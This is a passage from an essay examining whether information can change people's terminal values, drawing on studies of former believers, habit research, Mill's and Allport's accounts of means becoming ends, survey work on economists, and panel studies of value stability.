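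The study compared groups at one time, so it can't show how the doctrine affected anyone. People who are terrified of death may be more likely to enter a monastery, or years of thinking about death may make it more frightening. The monks may also have professed the doctrine without fully believing it. Parfit mentions that early Buddhists thought it very hard to believe, and that monks meditate to absorb it. Still, if thousands of hours of instruction leave the fear in place, Parfit's experience is probably unusual. Belief in the self may matter more to other attitudes, since Nichols and colleagues cite earlier work in which that belief affected how much people gave to charity.

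### Which values outlast a religion?

Far more people lose a religion than change their minds about personal identity, and psychologists have followed some of them for years. Most of these studies use Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values, including tradition, conformity, security, benevolence, hedonism and self-direction.

*The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) used a survey that questioned young Americans four times between adolescence and their twenties. Those who had left a religion valued security, conformity and tradition less than those who had stayed, but more than those who had never had one. According to Gayman's *'Residue effect'* (2021), the pattern was clearest among former evangelicals. Leavers also valued self-direction, hedonism and achievement more than people who had never been religious. Religion seems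 to have a less lasting effect on benevolence. *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done*, an article in The Conversation by two members of the team, reports no significant difference in benevolence between leavers and the never religious.

Psychologists call this pattern religious residue, and it appears in behaviour too. *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes a study in which 1,626 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong could give part of their payment to Save the Children. Religious people gave the most, former believers less and people who had never believed the least. But the researchers had asked about religion beforehand, and Young points out that this may have reminded some participants to be generous. In a New Zealand panel study from 2009 to 2017, people who lost their religion were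 much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

If former believers had valued tradition and conformity only as ways of pleasing God, those values should have gone when the belief did. Their partial survival suggests that they had some other support. People may have come to hold them for their own sake, or to please their parents, or they may have been means that outlived their purpose. In *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021), Van Tongeren and colleagues found the same three steps in moral concerns such as loyalty and respect for authority, in samples of 312 and 957 people. A four-wave study of 2,071 young people suggested that the residue may fade with time. Slow fading is hard to explain if a deeper end always supports these values, because that end should still support them ten years later.

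But people who leave a faith may already have had different values before they left. *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) followed 632 Chinese Protestants, 188 of whom left the faith within three years, and measured their values before and after. The leavers' values changed no differently from those of people who stayed, except that leavers came to care more about stimulation, meaning novelty and excitement. Jarrett (2018) explains in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* that future leavers already placed less value than stayers on conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more on self-direction, hedonism and power. This selection effect could produce much of the gap between leavers and stayers in the American data even if losing faith changed nobody's values.

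This seems to support the empirical version of the stability claim, but three years may be the wrong window. Hui and colleagues suspect that values begin to change long before people leave their religion. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, found that the beliefs of 450 Dutch people who left Christianity declined before, during and after their departure. Someone's loss of belief therefore doesn't happen on the day he stops ticking "Christian" on a form, and a survey that starts a year earlier may miss most of its effect on him.

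Studies of believers suggest that religion affects values. In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues followed 695 Chinese adults for about three years. With starting values accounted for, Christians ended up about a third of a point higher on tradition than non-believers, on a scale from −1 to 7, and slightly lower on hedonism and self-direction. A related study, *In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion*, followed 455 non-Christians, of whom 46 converted. Their earlier values didn't predict who would convert, though with so few converts the researchers could easily have missed a difference. Some of the converts' values changed afterwards, but converts gain a congregation, sermons and new friends along with a belief, so it is hard to attribute the changes to the belief alone.

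None of these questionnaires asked whether people had wanted to serve God for its own sake, and many may not have. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a survey of 1,304 American adults, found that religious people, former believers and people who had never believed did not differ significantly in cooperative moral values, such as loyalty to family and deference to authority. Only 20 percent of the former believers said they had once been deeply committed to their religion. If that is typical, most of the people in the residue studies never held serving God as an end in itself, and the evidence about those who did comes mainly from their own stories.

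## Do means turn into ends?

Former believers who once valued tradition only as a way to please God may have come to value it for its own sake. John Stuart Mill thought this kind of change was common, and his main example was money.

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is no more desirable to begin with than a pile of shiny stones. People want it at first for what it buys. But because money keeps leading to things they want, they come to associate it with those things, and some end up wanting it for itself. Mill's evidence was that a person's desire to own money can be stronger than his desire to spend it, and can keep growing while he loses interest in everything it would buy. He thought people come to love power, fame and virtue in much the same way.

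Mill also believed that people desire nothing but happiness, so he said that money had become part of such a person's happiness. G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill could not consistently say both that people want only pleasure and that they want money for itself. Moore seems right, because a bank balance is not a pleasure. But even if we accept Mill's answer, the person now wants money for its own sake, when he used to want it only as a means.

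This matters to the stability claim because new information could eventually change terminal values too. Suppose a man reads that shop vegetables contain dangerous amounts of pesticide, so he starts growing his own. At first he only wants safe food. Ten years later, he learns that the shop vegetables were safe all along, but he keeps the garden because he has come to love gardening. What he read changed an instrumental value straight away and a terminal value years later, and he kept the new terminal value after learning that the original belief was false.

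Gardening was the immediate cause of the change in his ends, but he would never have started gardening without the article. So the empirical version of the claim holds only if it is limited to the direct effects of information. The rational version is unaffected, because the article gave him no reason to love gardening for itself. And unlike Kate when she chose surgery, he didn't set out to find something to care about.

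### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport built a general theory from cases like these. His contemporary William McDougall had traced all adult motives to a few instincts. On his account, the parental instinct drove both a collector of bric-a-brac and a kindly philanthropist. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy.

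In one of his examples, a man first goes to sea to earn a living, and still longs for the sea after he has become a rich banker. In another, a student takes a subject because it is compulsory or the class meets at a convenient hour, and it absorbs her for the rest of her life. A third is a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money.

These stories are believable, but they don't rule out other explanations. The banker may miss the friends he had on board, or being 20. Allport's experimental evidence has a different problem, which is that a behavior can outlast its original cause without being valued. In one study, a researcher irritated rats' ears by painting them with a sticky liquid, and a month later the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often, although a microscope showed no irritation. Allport also cited phobias, tics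 and stammering, which outlast their original causes too but aren't things people value.

McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the theory. If doing things makes us want to do them for their own sake, he argued, we should be most passionate about what we have practised most, but few people have a passion for getting dressed. Allport answered that only unfinished activities motivate us for their own sake. A child learning to speak will talk for the sake of talking, but loses that urge once speech is automatic. A scholar never finishes learning, so she keeps her urge to learn. This answer also fits the miser, since he can always add to his savings. It doesn't fit another of Allport's examples, a city-dweller who longs for the hills where he grew up, because he isn't trying to complete or perfect anything.

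### How a stored value can outlast its reason

Neuroscientists have a more exact account of how behaviour can outlast its purpose. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review research on two ways of choosing an action. In goal-directed control, an animal works out what the action will lead to and how much it wants that now. In habitual control, it relies on how much reward the action has brought in the past. *Motivational control of habits* (2025) describes habitual control as retrieving a stored value from memory, without modelling the consequences.

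A simple rule for updating a stored value V after each reward is

V_new = V_old + a × (R − V_old)

where R is how good the latest reward was and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat gets a food pellet worth 10 each time it presses a lever, and that a is 0.1. The stored value of pressing starts at 0 and rises to 1 after the first press, 1.9 after the second and about 8.8 after the twentieth.

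Now the rat learns, away from the lever, that the pellets make it sick. If the rat worked out the consequences of pressing, the value of pressing would immediately drop to zero or below. But the stored value is still 8.8, because the rule changes it only when the rat presses the lever and experiences the result. Someone who values a prescription without checking whether the pharmacy has any penicillin is taking the same kind of shortcut.

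Researchers use this difference to find out which kind of control an animal is using. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard experiment. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for pellets. They then spoil the reward, either by letting the rats eat pellets until they are full or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating. They put the rats back with the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. After moderate training, rats press less than they would for food they still want, but after very long training they carry on pressing.

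*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) suggests that pressing the lever is still a means here, though it looks as if it has become an end. The rats in that study had learned to associate sucrose pellets with sickness, but they pressed as much as other rats as long as no pellets arrived. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the others, as we would expect if they had been relying on an out-of-date stored value. If they had come to want to press the lever for its own sake, a few unwanted pellets should have mattered less. Long training doesn't always make rats insensitive to the reward either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk their fill of it, even after at least 100 training sessions.

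### Do people form habits like this?

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in a small study of 31 people. The participants learned to press keys for two snacks, ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and then had another chance to press. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

De Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to show that more practice makes people less sensitive to the loss of a reward. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. Students with much more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

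*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some people who seem to keep going out of habit in these experiments may still want the outcome. The researchers had 107 students press keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, both worth money, and then announced that each new gold bar would cost the students money. Three days of training made the students no more likely to keep pressing for gold than one day did. About two-thirds cut back sharply, and many of the rest cut back somewhat. Those who changed least tended to be those who still rated gold as pleasant, so some of them had probably misunderstood the announcement. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments with snacks. Someone who is full may still want a snack to take home, in which case pressing the key is a sensible way to get it.

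A different kind of test had the same result. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key made a reward more likely at first and less likely later. In three experiments, people with three days of extra practice slowed their pressing as much as people with less practice.

People do form habits, but they seem to override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned which key went with which picture, then had to switch some of the keys. Longer practice led to more of the old responses, but only when people had to answer very quickly. If a want disappears when someone has an extra moment to think, it probably isn't a terminal value. These experiments don't refute Mill, because nobody would expect a student to value pressing a key for its own sake after three days. But they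 do mean that the results from overtrained rats give his theory very little support.

### When the activity and the reward fuse

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, come closer to what Mill had in mind, because their theory covers what people enjoy as well as what they do. They propose that we experience an activity as its own end when it fuses in our minds with the goal it serves. This fusion should be stronger if the activity and the goal often occur together, if the activity serves few other goals and the goal has few other means, if the two resemble each other, and if the activity achieves the goal quickly.

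Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, who both worked on the theory, tested the last of these predictions in *It's about time* (2018). In some of their five studies, they gave people a bonus for doing a task, some sooner than others. People who got the bonus earlier were more interested in the task for its own sake than people who got it later or not at all, which would not be expected if a reward simply replaced interest in the task. Fishbach and Woolley's *The structure of intrinsic motivation* describes one way to measure such interest, which is to see whether people want to find the last difference between two pictures after the experiment is over and they have been paid. The early bonus made the activity more enjoyable without making its outcome seem more important, and it worked partly by strengthening the association between the activity and the reward.

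So a reward can make people like the activity that earns it, at least for a short time, but it can also have the opposite effect. Fishbach and Woolley recount a 1973 study in which young children who already enjoyed drawing received an award for it, with a gold star and a red ribbon. Once there was no award to win, they drew much less. On the fusion theory, drawing had been only a way for the children to express themselves, and the award gave it a competing purpose. An economics student who starts reading the news to pass an exam might therefore come to love it, while one who already loved it might come to love it less.

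Some fused activities specify an end rather than being means that have turned into ends. Fishbach and Woolley imagine an author who feels that she truly expresses herself only when she writes. For her, expressing herself consists of writing, so she has specified her end, as the student did when she settled on physiotherapy. To support Mill's claim, we need cases in which someone still wants the activity after it has stopped serving the goal. The task with the bonus is such a case, but it lasted minutes rather than years.

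Many means never become enjoyable. People join gyms every January to get fit, but *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* (2025) notes that many have given up their resolutions by the middle of February, and attributes this partly to a lack of intrinsic motivation. Plenty of people also work at the same job for 30 years without coming to like it.

### Genes that other genes depend on

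The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused, and he draws an analogy with plant genes. Plants seldom lose or change the genes they need to make chlorophyll, because these genes came early, many later genes evolved to work with them, and almost any change to them would now break something else. We could call these genes "terminal" and say that the plant's other genes exist to pass them on. This would predict a good deal about how plants evolve, but there are no terminal genes.

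Ngo suggests that people's values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few values and finds strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched, and the child then needs further strategies to carry them out. On this view, we can describe which of a person's goals control others, and which would be easy to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

The analogy explains well why some values are hard to change, but a value can be hard to change without being an end. Imagine a shopkeeper who decided at 20 to be honest because honest shops keep their customers. By 50, his marriage, his friendships and his reputation all depend on his honesty, and he could hardly give it up. He might still care about it only for the sake of those things. We could find out by asking whether he would mind lying to a stranger he will never meet again. People also love some things the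 first time they try them, before anything else in their lives depends on them.

Still, if Ngo is right, it is hard to identify terminal values by their stability, because an entrenched means can last longer than an end. If the shopkeeper read that dishonest shops make more money, he would probably stay honest, because so much else depends on his honesty. But he might lose his taste for chocolate, which he wanted for its own sake, after one bout of food poisoning.

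### Is the miser's saving only a habit?

Someone who thinks that ends are stable can reply that a leftover habit is not a value. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that habits and the pursuit of goals are separate processes, although they interact. Mill made the same distinction, accepting that people may keep doing from habit what they no longer desire, sometimes against their better judgement. His miser is therefore an example of a means becoming an end only if he desires money for itself and isn't just hoarding it from habit.

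Imagine a retired plumber whose parents often ran out of food. He learned as a boy that families with savings could get through a bad month, and he has saved ever since. At 75 he has £2 million and no heirs, and he heats only one room of his house.

First, does he keep saving once he notices that he has no need to? His accountant points out that he could spend £60,000 a year until he is 105 and still have money left. If he is surprised and turns the heating on, he was probably saving out of habit, or because he had misjudged the risk of running out. But if he agrees with every figure, reviews them each month, as Brandt might have advised, and still keeps saving, he is no longer like the students with the keys, who mostly stopped when they understood that gold would cost them money.

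He also sits in the cold to save money and walks two miles to avoid a bus fare. People often flip a light switch out of habit during a power cut, but they wouldn't walk two miles to do it. His sacrifices show that he isn't acting automatically, but they don't show what he wants the money for. People also make sacrifices for things they want only as a means, and someone with a compulsion may wash her hands until they bleed.

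So it helps to ask whether the plumber endorses his saving. Suppose he could take a pill that would make him indifferent to his bank balance. If he would take it with relief, his saving is more like one of Allport's phobias. If he would refuse it, as a musician might refuse a pill that made her indifferent to music, he values saving in the fullest sense. But a value can be terminal without being endorsed. People can want something for its own sake and wish they didn't, so even if the plumber took the pill, money might still have been an end for him.

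Even a plumber who passes all three tests might want safety rather than money. He knows the accountant's figures are right, but he may be afraid of a war or a banking collapse. To rule this out, we would have to imagine that somebody guaranteed him a comfortable life whatever happened, and that he believed it. If he then started spending freely, he had been saving for safety. If he still walked home in the rain to save the bus fare, he would seem to want the money for its own sake.

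He would presumably lose interest in his banknotes if hyperinflation made them worthless, because he wants to be rich and worthless paper would no longer make him so. His loss of interest therefore wouldn't show that he had wanted the notes for what they could buy.

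## How can anyone tell which kind of value has changed?

Suppose that at 76 the plumber reads a book about child poverty and gives most of his £2 million away. If he used to want money for its own sake, he seems to have lost a terminal value because of what he read. A defender of the stability claim can reply that he only ever wanted the money so that he could feel he had done well in life, and that the book showed him a better way to get that feeling.

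This is relabelling, which means explaining any apparent change of ends by saying the old end was instrumental all along. The explanation may be true of the plumber. But the defender, like Millgram's critic, chooses the deeper want after seeing what happened, so nothing the plumber did could count against the stability claim. If he had burned the money, the defender could have said he wanted peace of mind.

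Her opponents can cheat in the same way. When the shopper heard about the earthquake and took his keys out of his pocket, they could say that he had valued carrying keys for its own sake and that the news made him stop.

Both sides can avoid this by identifying a person's ends before the information arrives. Suppose someone had asked the plumber a year earlier whether he would still want his savings if he already felt sure he had done well in life, and he had said yes. When he later gave the money away, the defender could not say he had wanted it only to feel sure of that. She could propose another want, but she would have to name it in advance too. She could also say that he had been wrong about himself, as Greenberg was when he thought he cared only about happiness and suffering, so it helps to know what the plumber did as well as what he said.

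### The death penalty and deterrence

A man supports the death penalty and says that it deters people from committing murder. Then he reads research concluding that it doesn't.

If he stops supporting executions, he probably valued them as a means to fewer murders, and he may want fewer murders as much as ever, as the stability claim predicts. But perhaps the research came with the life stories of condemned prisoners, and he began to care what happened to them. To find out, we could show him a later study that did find a deterrent effect. If he went back to supporting executions, his ends had probably stayed the same.

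If he keeps his view and gives no new reason, we need to know whether he believes the research. If he thinks it is wrong, he has had no reason to change his mind about anything. If he believes it, deterrence can't have been his only reason.

He might instead keep his view and say that murderers deserve to die, whatever the effect on crime. Perhaps he always wanted both retribution and deterrence, as the runner wanted both the exercise and a healthy heart, or perhaps he only ever wanted retribution. Baron writes in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* that people drawn to a party by one issue, such as abortion, come to see its position on other issues, such as taxes, as a further reason to vote for it. Someone who wants murderers to suffer might likewise come to believe that executions deter murder, and give that as his reason because it sounds more respectable.

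Or he may have had no interest in retribution until he needed a new argument, and then come to want it for its own sake after a few months of making that argument. In that case, the research indirectly led him to a new end, and he is a counterexample to the empirical version of the stability claim.

He would say the same thing in all these cases. To tell them apart, we could ask him, before he sees the research, whether he would want a murderer executed if the murderer would never leave prison or hurt anyone there and the execution would stay secret. Such an execution could not deter anybody, so if the man says yes, he already cares about retribution. If he says no before reading the research and yes a year later, he has probably acquired a new end.

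Opinion polls are hard to interpret without a question like this. According to the University of Michigan's *Professor traces public support for the death penalty* (1995), nearly three-quarters of Americans favoured capital punishment by then, up from 47 percent in 1966, although belief in deterrence had been falling. Retribution was by far the most common reason they gave, and they mentioned deterrence less often than ten years before.

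The public as a whole was giving new reasons for its view, but the polls don't show that any individual swapped one reason for another. Gross and Ellsworth (1994), in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, point out that crime had also risen despite politicians' repeated promises to get tough on it, which could have made people angrier with criminals. They recommend more research on the emotional side of these attitudes.

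### Asking people to suppose the facts

Researchers can also ask people what they would think if a given fact were true. In a 2012 survey, people gave their views on public policies and then considered what they would think if the policies they favoured had bad consequences. About a third changed their position, but about a third of those with the strongest views became even more committed.

The people who changed may not have wanted the policy only as a means. Someone may value freedom as an end and still give up a policy that protects it after imagining that the policy leads to thousands of deaths, just as the brother would have withheld the penicillin to save the Earth. It would be better to ask people whether they would still support a policy without the benefit they expect from it, as the research on deterrence did, than to ask them to imagine an added harm.

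The people who became more committed are also hard to classify. If they had wanted the policy only for its results, imagining bad results should not have made them want it more. They may have become more committed because they felt challenged, as people sometimes do when they meet evidence against their views. Or they may have objected to the idea that the policy should depend on its consequences, as we would expect if they valued it for its own sake.

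*Identifying and Measuring Conditional Policy Preferences* describes two large survey experiments that used a related method to find out under what conditions people would support reopening local schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. These answers need the same care, because a mother may want her son to see his friends for its own sake, but not while the virus is spreading.

Conditional surveys feature in a debate about whether political opponents want different things. One argument is that on the issues the public considers most important, most citizens agree about ends but disagree about which policies would achieve them. They may not realise this, because someone who finds the facts obvious may not notice that her opponents dispute them, and so assumes that their values are worse than hers. Yudkowsky described the same mistake in the argument over gun control.

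The 2012 survey gives this argument some support, because it shows that many people's policy views depend on what they believe about consequences. But most respondents did not change their position. Some may have thought the policy would still do more good than harm, and others may have refused to take the supposition seriously, so we can't conclude that they all disagree about ends.

### Do economists disagree about facts or values?

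The economist Milton Friedman thought that people usually disagree about economic policy because they predict different effects. If he was right, specialists' policy views should follow their estimates of those effects. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) tested this on economists at leading American research universities, 65 of them specialists in labour economics and 69 in public economics, which covers taxes and government spending.

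The economists marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how strongly they favoured various policies. They also gave their best estimates of relevant quantities, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose, and answered four questions about values, such as whether efficiency matters more than equity.

Fuchs and colleagues then calculated correlations between the answers. A correlation of 0 means two sets of answers have no straight-line relationship, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means we could predict one exactly from the other. The typical correlation between a value and a policy view, ignoring the sign, was 0.53 in labour economics and 0.35 in public economics. Between an estimate and a policy view, it was only 0.18 in labour economics and 0.13 in public economics.

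The minimum wage was the clearest case. Labour economists' answers to the values questions accounted for about half of the variation in their support for raising it, while their estimates of how many teenage jobs the increase would eliminate accounted for less than 3 percent.

But estimates mattered more on some issues. Economists who attributed more of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination were more opposed to ending affirmative action. Those who expected state funding of schools to raise test scores more were also more in favour of it. On school funding, economists' estimates accounted for about twice as much of the variation in their positions as their values did.

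These results seem to show that even experts disagree mainly about ends, but Fuchs and colleagues discuss the objection that their values questions did not measure ends. An economist who thinks that redistribution does great damage to the economy might say that she puts little value on equity because of that damage. Her answer would then express a view about policy rather than about ends.

They were not persuaded, partly because answers about values correlated more strongly with policy views than policy views did with one another. That reply seems weak, because we would expect the same pattern if an economist's answer about values just summarized her policy views. An average usually correlates more strongly with each of its parts than the parts do with one another.

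The answers to two of their own questions suggest that the objection is partly right. One question asked whether the economists wanted more redistribution of income. The other asked the same thing but told them to assume no loss of efficiency. In public economics, support was about 16 points higher on the second question. The economists' ends presumably did not change between the two questions, so some of them had based their answers to the first partly on the loss of efficiency they expected.

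Whether 16 points is a big difference depends on how much the economists' answers varied to begin with. Researchers measure this with the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. The SD for the first question was 21 points, so the difference was about 0.8 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, someone in the middle who moves up by 0.8 SD passes about 29 percent of the group, compared with about 8 percent for a move of 0.2 SD.

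SDs make it possible to compare results from different scales. The Chinese Christians ended up a third of a point higher on tradition than non-believers, but whether that is a large difference depends on the SD. The difference was a third of an SD if the SD was 1 point, and a sixth if the SD was 2 points.

But an effect in SDs is still an average, so we can't tell from it who changed. If the average rose by 6 points, everyone could have moved by 6, or a fifth of the group could have moved by 30 while nobody else moved. In the second case, a few people might have acquired a new end while everyone else kept their old ones.

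Labour economists also supported redistribution more when they could ignore the loss of efficiency, but with a smaller difference of about 12 points. Fuchs and colleagues concluded that specialists in public economics care more about efficiency. They suggest that this may be because the field deals constantly with the trade-off between efficiency and equity. If years of studying that trade-off made them care more about efficiency, their work may have changed one of their ends.

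People who already cared about efficiency may also have been more likely to choose public economics. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that existed before the experience thought to have caused it. For example, the Protestants who left their faith already had different values from those who stayed. To rule out a selection effect among economists, researchers would need to measure students' values before they chose a field and follow them for years, or assign them to fields at random, which few students would accept.

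### What do values questionnaires measure?

Psychologists' questionnaires cover far more than economics. Many descend from the Rokeach Value Survey, in which people rank 18 "terminal" values, such as a world at peace, family security and a comfortable life, by their importance as guiding principles in life. They then do the same with 18 "instrumental" values, such as being honest, polite, clean or ambitious.

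Rokeach's instrumental values are ways of behaving, not means in the philosophical sense. Many people value honesty for its own sake. A comfortable life is on his terminal list, but a man might want one only because he thinks it will help him find a wife. Rokeach accepted that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another. So if a course changed how students ranked honesty and politeness but not how they ranked peace and freedom, this would not be evidence for the stability claim, despite the labels.

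In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) asked people to rate each of 56 values from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance) instead of ranking them. A person's rating of equality can rise without any other rating changing, whereas in a ranking equality can move up only if another value moves down, even if the person cares about that other value as much as ever.

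Schwartz grouped most of these values into ten types and arranged them in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature. Neighbouring types have similar aims. Power and achievement, for example, both involve social esteem. Opposite types tend to conflict, since someone who follows inherited customs will often have to forgo novelty, and someone pursuing success may have less time to help others.

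He tested this on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. For each sample, he mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. The circle's opposition between openness to change and conserving what exists appeared in 96 samples, and its other main opposition, between advancing oneself and caring about others, appeared in 94. Only ten samples matched the exact order of the ten types.

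The circle offers a rough check on whether someone's priorities have really changed. If a year abroad made a student care much more about novelty and excitement, we would expect her to rate tradition lower too. If her rating of "a varied life" was the only one that changed, she might just have read the phrase differently.

Schwartz found no sign of Rokeach's division between terminal and instrumental values. His survey still had two lists, one of nouns and one of adjectives, but the values on the map did not separate by list. An earlier paper, *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), had found the division in every sample. Schwartz thinks such results probably arose because people used the scale differently on the second list. In his own survey, people chose their most and least important values on each list before rating the rest, which kept their use of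 the scale steady.

In another study he cites, 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values in both forms, for example as "honesty" and as "honest". The wording barely affected how important they thought each value was.

Schwartz suggested that researchers might drop the division. That seems right for Rokeach's version, which is largely a difference in grammar. But Schwartz's finding doesn't show that people fail to distinguish ends from means, because neither list covered their reasons for wanting things. Someone who rates wealth at 6 may want it for its own sake or to pay for an operation.

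These questionnaires measure value priorities, the relative importance people give to broad values. If someone's priorities stay the same after she learns a great deal, that is some evidence that her ends have stayed the same too. If her priorities change, her ends may have changed, or she may have changed her mind about what the things she values lead to. For example, a woman might rate national security higher after reading that war is likely, even though she wants her family to be safe as much as before.

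### Different values, or different situations?

A rating can also change because the rater has come to understand a word differently. Ragsdale asked people to explain the values they had ranked on Rokeach's survey in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. Those who ranked equality first tended to mean something different by it from those who ranked it last. A sociology student might therefore move equality up her list because she now takes it to mean equal opportunity instead of equal incomes.

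Ragsdale draws on an argument that the psychologist Karl Duncker made in 1939 and Solomon Asch developed in 1952. Anthropologists had described societies that approved of what others condemned, and some people concluded that humans share no basic values. Duncker replied that this follows only if the societies are judging the same thing.

Duncker's example was lending money at interest, which people in biblical times considered a sin and most people now accept. In the ancient world, people usually borrowed because they were desperate, so a lender who charged interest was profiting from someone's misfortune. Under capitalism, many borrowers use the money to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker concluded that the meaning of lending had changed and that each meaning had its own valuation, so people had not changed their valuation of usury.

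We can test this by looking at cases where the old meaning survives. Many people who pay interest on a mortgage without complaint are still angry at lenders who charge desperate families enormous rates. We would expect this if they share the ancient objection to exploiting people in need.

If Duncker and Asch were right about most moral differences, that would support the empirical version of the stability claim, because information would change how people see and judge a situation without changing their ends. But it would not show that people learn only about means. Someone who discovers that a loan is for a factory and not for bread learns what kind of act the lending is, as well as what it will lead to.

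Asch's version of the argument is also open to relabelling, because whenever two groups disagree, a defender can say they must see the situation differently. Ragsdale applies the argument to abortion, where opponents generally believe the foetus is a fully human being and supporters generally deny it. But two people could agree about everything biologists know about a foetus and still disagree about whether it is fully human, because one of them uses "fully human" to mean that it has a right to life. Their different "meanings" would then include the moral disagreement they are supposed to explain.

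Before asking two people whether fox hunting is wrong, we could get them to agree on a description of it, including how long the chase lasts, how much the fox suffers and what happens to foxes that aren't hunted. If they accept every detail and only one of them minds the suffering, they probably differ in their terminal values. Ragsdale complains that psychologists have mostly assumed, without checking, that people are judging the same thing.

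Drawing on more recent surveys, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) report in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* that there is considerable agreement across cultures about which values matter more. This is roughly what Duncker would have predicted, but Ragsdale's point about equality applies to agreement as well. Two people may both rank honesty highly, although one means never telling a lie and the other means paying what he owes.

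## How much do people's values change over the years?

In panel studies, some researchers have asked the same people the same questions about their values for more than 20 years. They use these studies to measure two kinds of change, either of which can easily happen without the other.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla rate tradition at 2, 4 and 6. Ten years later, they rate it at 3, 5 and 7. The average has risen by one point, but Carla still values tradition most and Ann least, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1. If Ann and Carla had swapped ratings instead, their changes would have cancelled out, leaving the average at 4, but the correlation would have been −1. Psychologists call this correlation rank-order stability. It measures how far people keep their places relative to one another, so an equal change in everyone's ratings doesn't affect it.

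A group's values can change on average while its members' rankings relative to one another stay mostly the same. In *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, people became less materialistic and less self-interested on average over three years, but their rankings were nearly as stable as rankings on personality traits.

### Two German panels

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought people's values form in their youth and then stay much the same. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two groups of Germans.

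The first group was 242 peace activists and sympathisers, who rated ten of Schwartz's values six times between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The researchers combined the ratings into four broad values: conservation (security, conformity and tradition), openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Scores on these broad values correlated at 0.48 to 0.69 between consecutive surveys, about three and a half years apart. Conservation changed most, rising by half a point on a nine-point scale, or about 0.4 SD. Openness to change dipped while the participants were in their thirties and recovered in their forties.

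The second group was 7,833 people from the general population, born at about the same time and surveyed between 1990 and 2016. Their averages changed more than the first group's, with conservation rising by about 0.6 SD and openness to change falling by about 0.7 SD. But this survey did not use Schwartz's questions. It measured conservation by how important people thought it was to have children and a happy relationship, and openness by how important they thought it was to travel and fulfil their potential. People can be expected to care more about having children at 45 than at 21. Also, nearly four-fifths of the group answered only in the earlier years or only in the later ones, so the comparison is largely between different people.

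Smallenbroek and colleagues concluded that adults' values are not stable, which seems right for the averages. They also point out that over 40 percent of the variation in the activists' ratings was between answers the same person gave at different times. This is weaker evidence of instability, because this variation includes the effects of passing moods and misread questions. Differences in people's long-term trends accounted for only about 3 to 6 percent of the variation.

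### Teenagers and older adults

Teenagers seem to change more than adults do in how strongly they hold a value compared with their peers. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, questioned 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Correlations between scores three years apart ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules. On average, the students came to care more about power over others and about nature, and less about pleasure, excitement and the welfare of people close to them.

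By contrast, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed 270 people who were 20 to 28 at the start and found average correlations of 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Some of the difference between the two studies may come from the questionnaires, because the teenagers' study measured 19 narrow values instead of ten broad ones, and narrower scores tend to be less reliable.

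In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They describe people's priorities as highly stable, except that women's conservation values were most stable at about age 50 and less stable afterwards. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who later reviewed the evidence in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, describe the stability in the same results as moderate.

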